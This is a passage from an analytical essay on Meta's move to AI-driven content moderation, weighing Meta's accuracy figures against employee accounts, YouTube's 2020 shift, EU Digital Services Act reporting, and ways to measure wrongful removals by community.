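The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports broader figures that Meta gave later. In Meta's tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. If human reviewers removed 1,000 posts and were wrong about 100 of them, and "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the new systems would remove 990 violating posts and 87 acceptable ones. Precision would rise from 90% to about 92%. Wrongful removals and missed violations would both fall, which would be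 an improvement by Meta's rules if the result holds on the live platforms.

Fewer mistakes overall can still leave some people worse off. Suppose that 5 of the 100 human mistakes involved reclaimed slurs. If the new systems made 15 such mistakes and 72 others, total mistakes would fall by 13%, but mistakes involving reclaimed slurs would triple.

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change was going badly (summarised in Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They said job cuts had left "skeleton teams". They also said AI systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. One employee said that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anybody who could help with a complicated case.

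*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate. The group can record only the cases it learns of, so part of the increase may come from more people knowing about the group. Meta denied any political bias and said that users could appeal.

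Meta's figures and its employees' account could both be accurate. Employees hear about the cases that went wrong, which may well be difficult ones that don't show up in an average. They also describe what happens after a mistake, which a test of accuracy doesn't measure. An author who can't reach a human being may leave over a mistake they would have shrugged off if the post had been restored within an hour. Precision on Facebook and Instagram was slightly higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous autumn, which is some evidence against a general collapse. But the figures stop in June, and Meta was still expanding its use of the new systems. According to The Decoder, Meta planned for language models to handle over 90% of human review requests for some kinds of content by the end of 2026.

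Meta is also changing how it measures missed offence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help to estimate prevalence, starting with the next set of reports. Figures from before and after that change may not be comparable. A worse problem would arise if similar models both removed content and checked what remained, because both might miss the same subtle insults, making the prevalence estimate too low.

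### YouTube's opposite choice in 2020

YouTube made the opposite change in March 2020. When the pandemic sent many of its reviewers home, it let automated systems remove more videos without human review and warned that some removals would be mistakes. The effect was visible in its figures for the next quarter.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
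| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

Removals nearly doubled and reinstatements almost quadrupled. But appeals uncover only a small part of the wrongful removals, because fewer than 3 in 100 removals were appealed. The 160,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of those removed. If all removals had been wrongful as often as the appealed ones, 49% of them would have been wrongful. The true figure was surely well below that, since people who know they have broken a rule have less reason to appeal, but a range of 1.4% to 49% is too wide to be of much use.

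Meta's sampling is better in this respect because it covers authors who never complain. YouTube's figures still show whether wrongful removals rose or fell when it became stricter, and Meta's show the same for when it became more permissive. Neither company published how many people it lost as a result, so we can't tell from these figures which choice was better for diverse participation.

### Error figures under European law

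The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms have to break these indicators down by official EU language. They must also report how many complaints users made about moderation decisions and how many decisions they reversed.

A breakdown by language is valuable because classifiers did much worse in Turkish than in French in the tests by Tonneau and colleagues. It also lets outsiders check, at least for EU languages, whether the new systems do poorly outside English, as Meta's employees have complained. But the Act itself doesn't say how to calculate the error rate, and a company can count the removals it has reversed much more easily than the offensive comments it never found.

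When a platform rejects a user's complaint, the law also lets the user take it to one of several independent bodies, such as Appeals Centre Europe, though their decisions don't bind the platforms. People can ask Appeals Centre Europe to review posts that a platform left up as well as posts it took down, so its cases can reveal both kinds of error. Its reviewers don't work for the platform, which is an advantage over Meta's precision samples, but they mostly apply the platform's own rules.

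The share of decisions that such a body overturns does not measure the platform's error rate, because people who take their cases further presumably have stronger cases than most. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 5% of the removals are wrongful. If 100 authors take their cases further and 70 win, the body overturns 70% of the decisions it reviews. Appeals Centre Europe also decides for the user by default when a platform fails to supply the disputed content, and these decisions reflect the platform's cooperation more than its classifier's accuracy.

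None of these sources gives error rates by community. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* has five measures for hateful conduct: prevalence, content acted on, the share found before anyone reported it, appeals, and restored content. It doesn't split any of them by the group attacked or by who wrote the post. Meta (2025), a report on Facebook under the European law, counts 391 official orders about hateful conduct but sorts them by type of offence, not by target. Language is the nearest substitute for community, but it can't separate gay or Black users from the people around them who speak the same language.

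Sorting errors by the group a post is about would be fairly simple, since Meta already has people label samples of posts. Sorting them by the author's group would be harder and riskier, because Meta would have to record or guess which users are gay, for instance. It could instead ask volunteers from a community to label a sample of removed posts and a sample of posts still up. Meta could then estimate both wrongful removals and missed offence by that community's own norm, without identifying any authors.

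### What a before-and-after comparison can't separate

Even perfect figures for each community would not show what the higher threshold did, because Meta also switched off some classifiers, began waiting for reports and loosened its rules at about the same time. It also started recommending political posts again, which may have brought hostile strangers into conversations they would never have found before. A new US president took office two weeks later. Any of these changes could have led to more insults or more complaints.

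Users leaving the platform can also distort the comparison. If the people most bothered by insults left in the spring of 2025, later surveys of active users would show less distress, and Meta would receive fewer reports. The platform might then seem to be recovering because the users hurt by the change had left.

The timing of the changes partly solves this problem. In a video that Sherman and colleagues quote, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the new hateful-conduct rules took effect worldwide immediately, but the enforcement changes would start in the US. So for a while, gay users in Canada had only the new rules, and those in the US also had weaker enforcement. If exits rose by 1 percentage point in Canada and by 3 in the US, the extra 2 points might be due to the weaker enforcement. American politics could also explain the difference, so including several other countries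 would make the comparison more convincing.

Meta could do better with an experiment that kept the old threshold for a random selection of discussion groups, raised it in the others, and applied the same rules in both. It could then compare how many members of each minority community were still posting a year later. To separate the effect of the rules, Meta could have people label samples from 2024 and 2026 under both the old and the new rules. The labelling would be cheap for a company of Meta's size, and Meta could still do it now if it has kept the 2024 samples.
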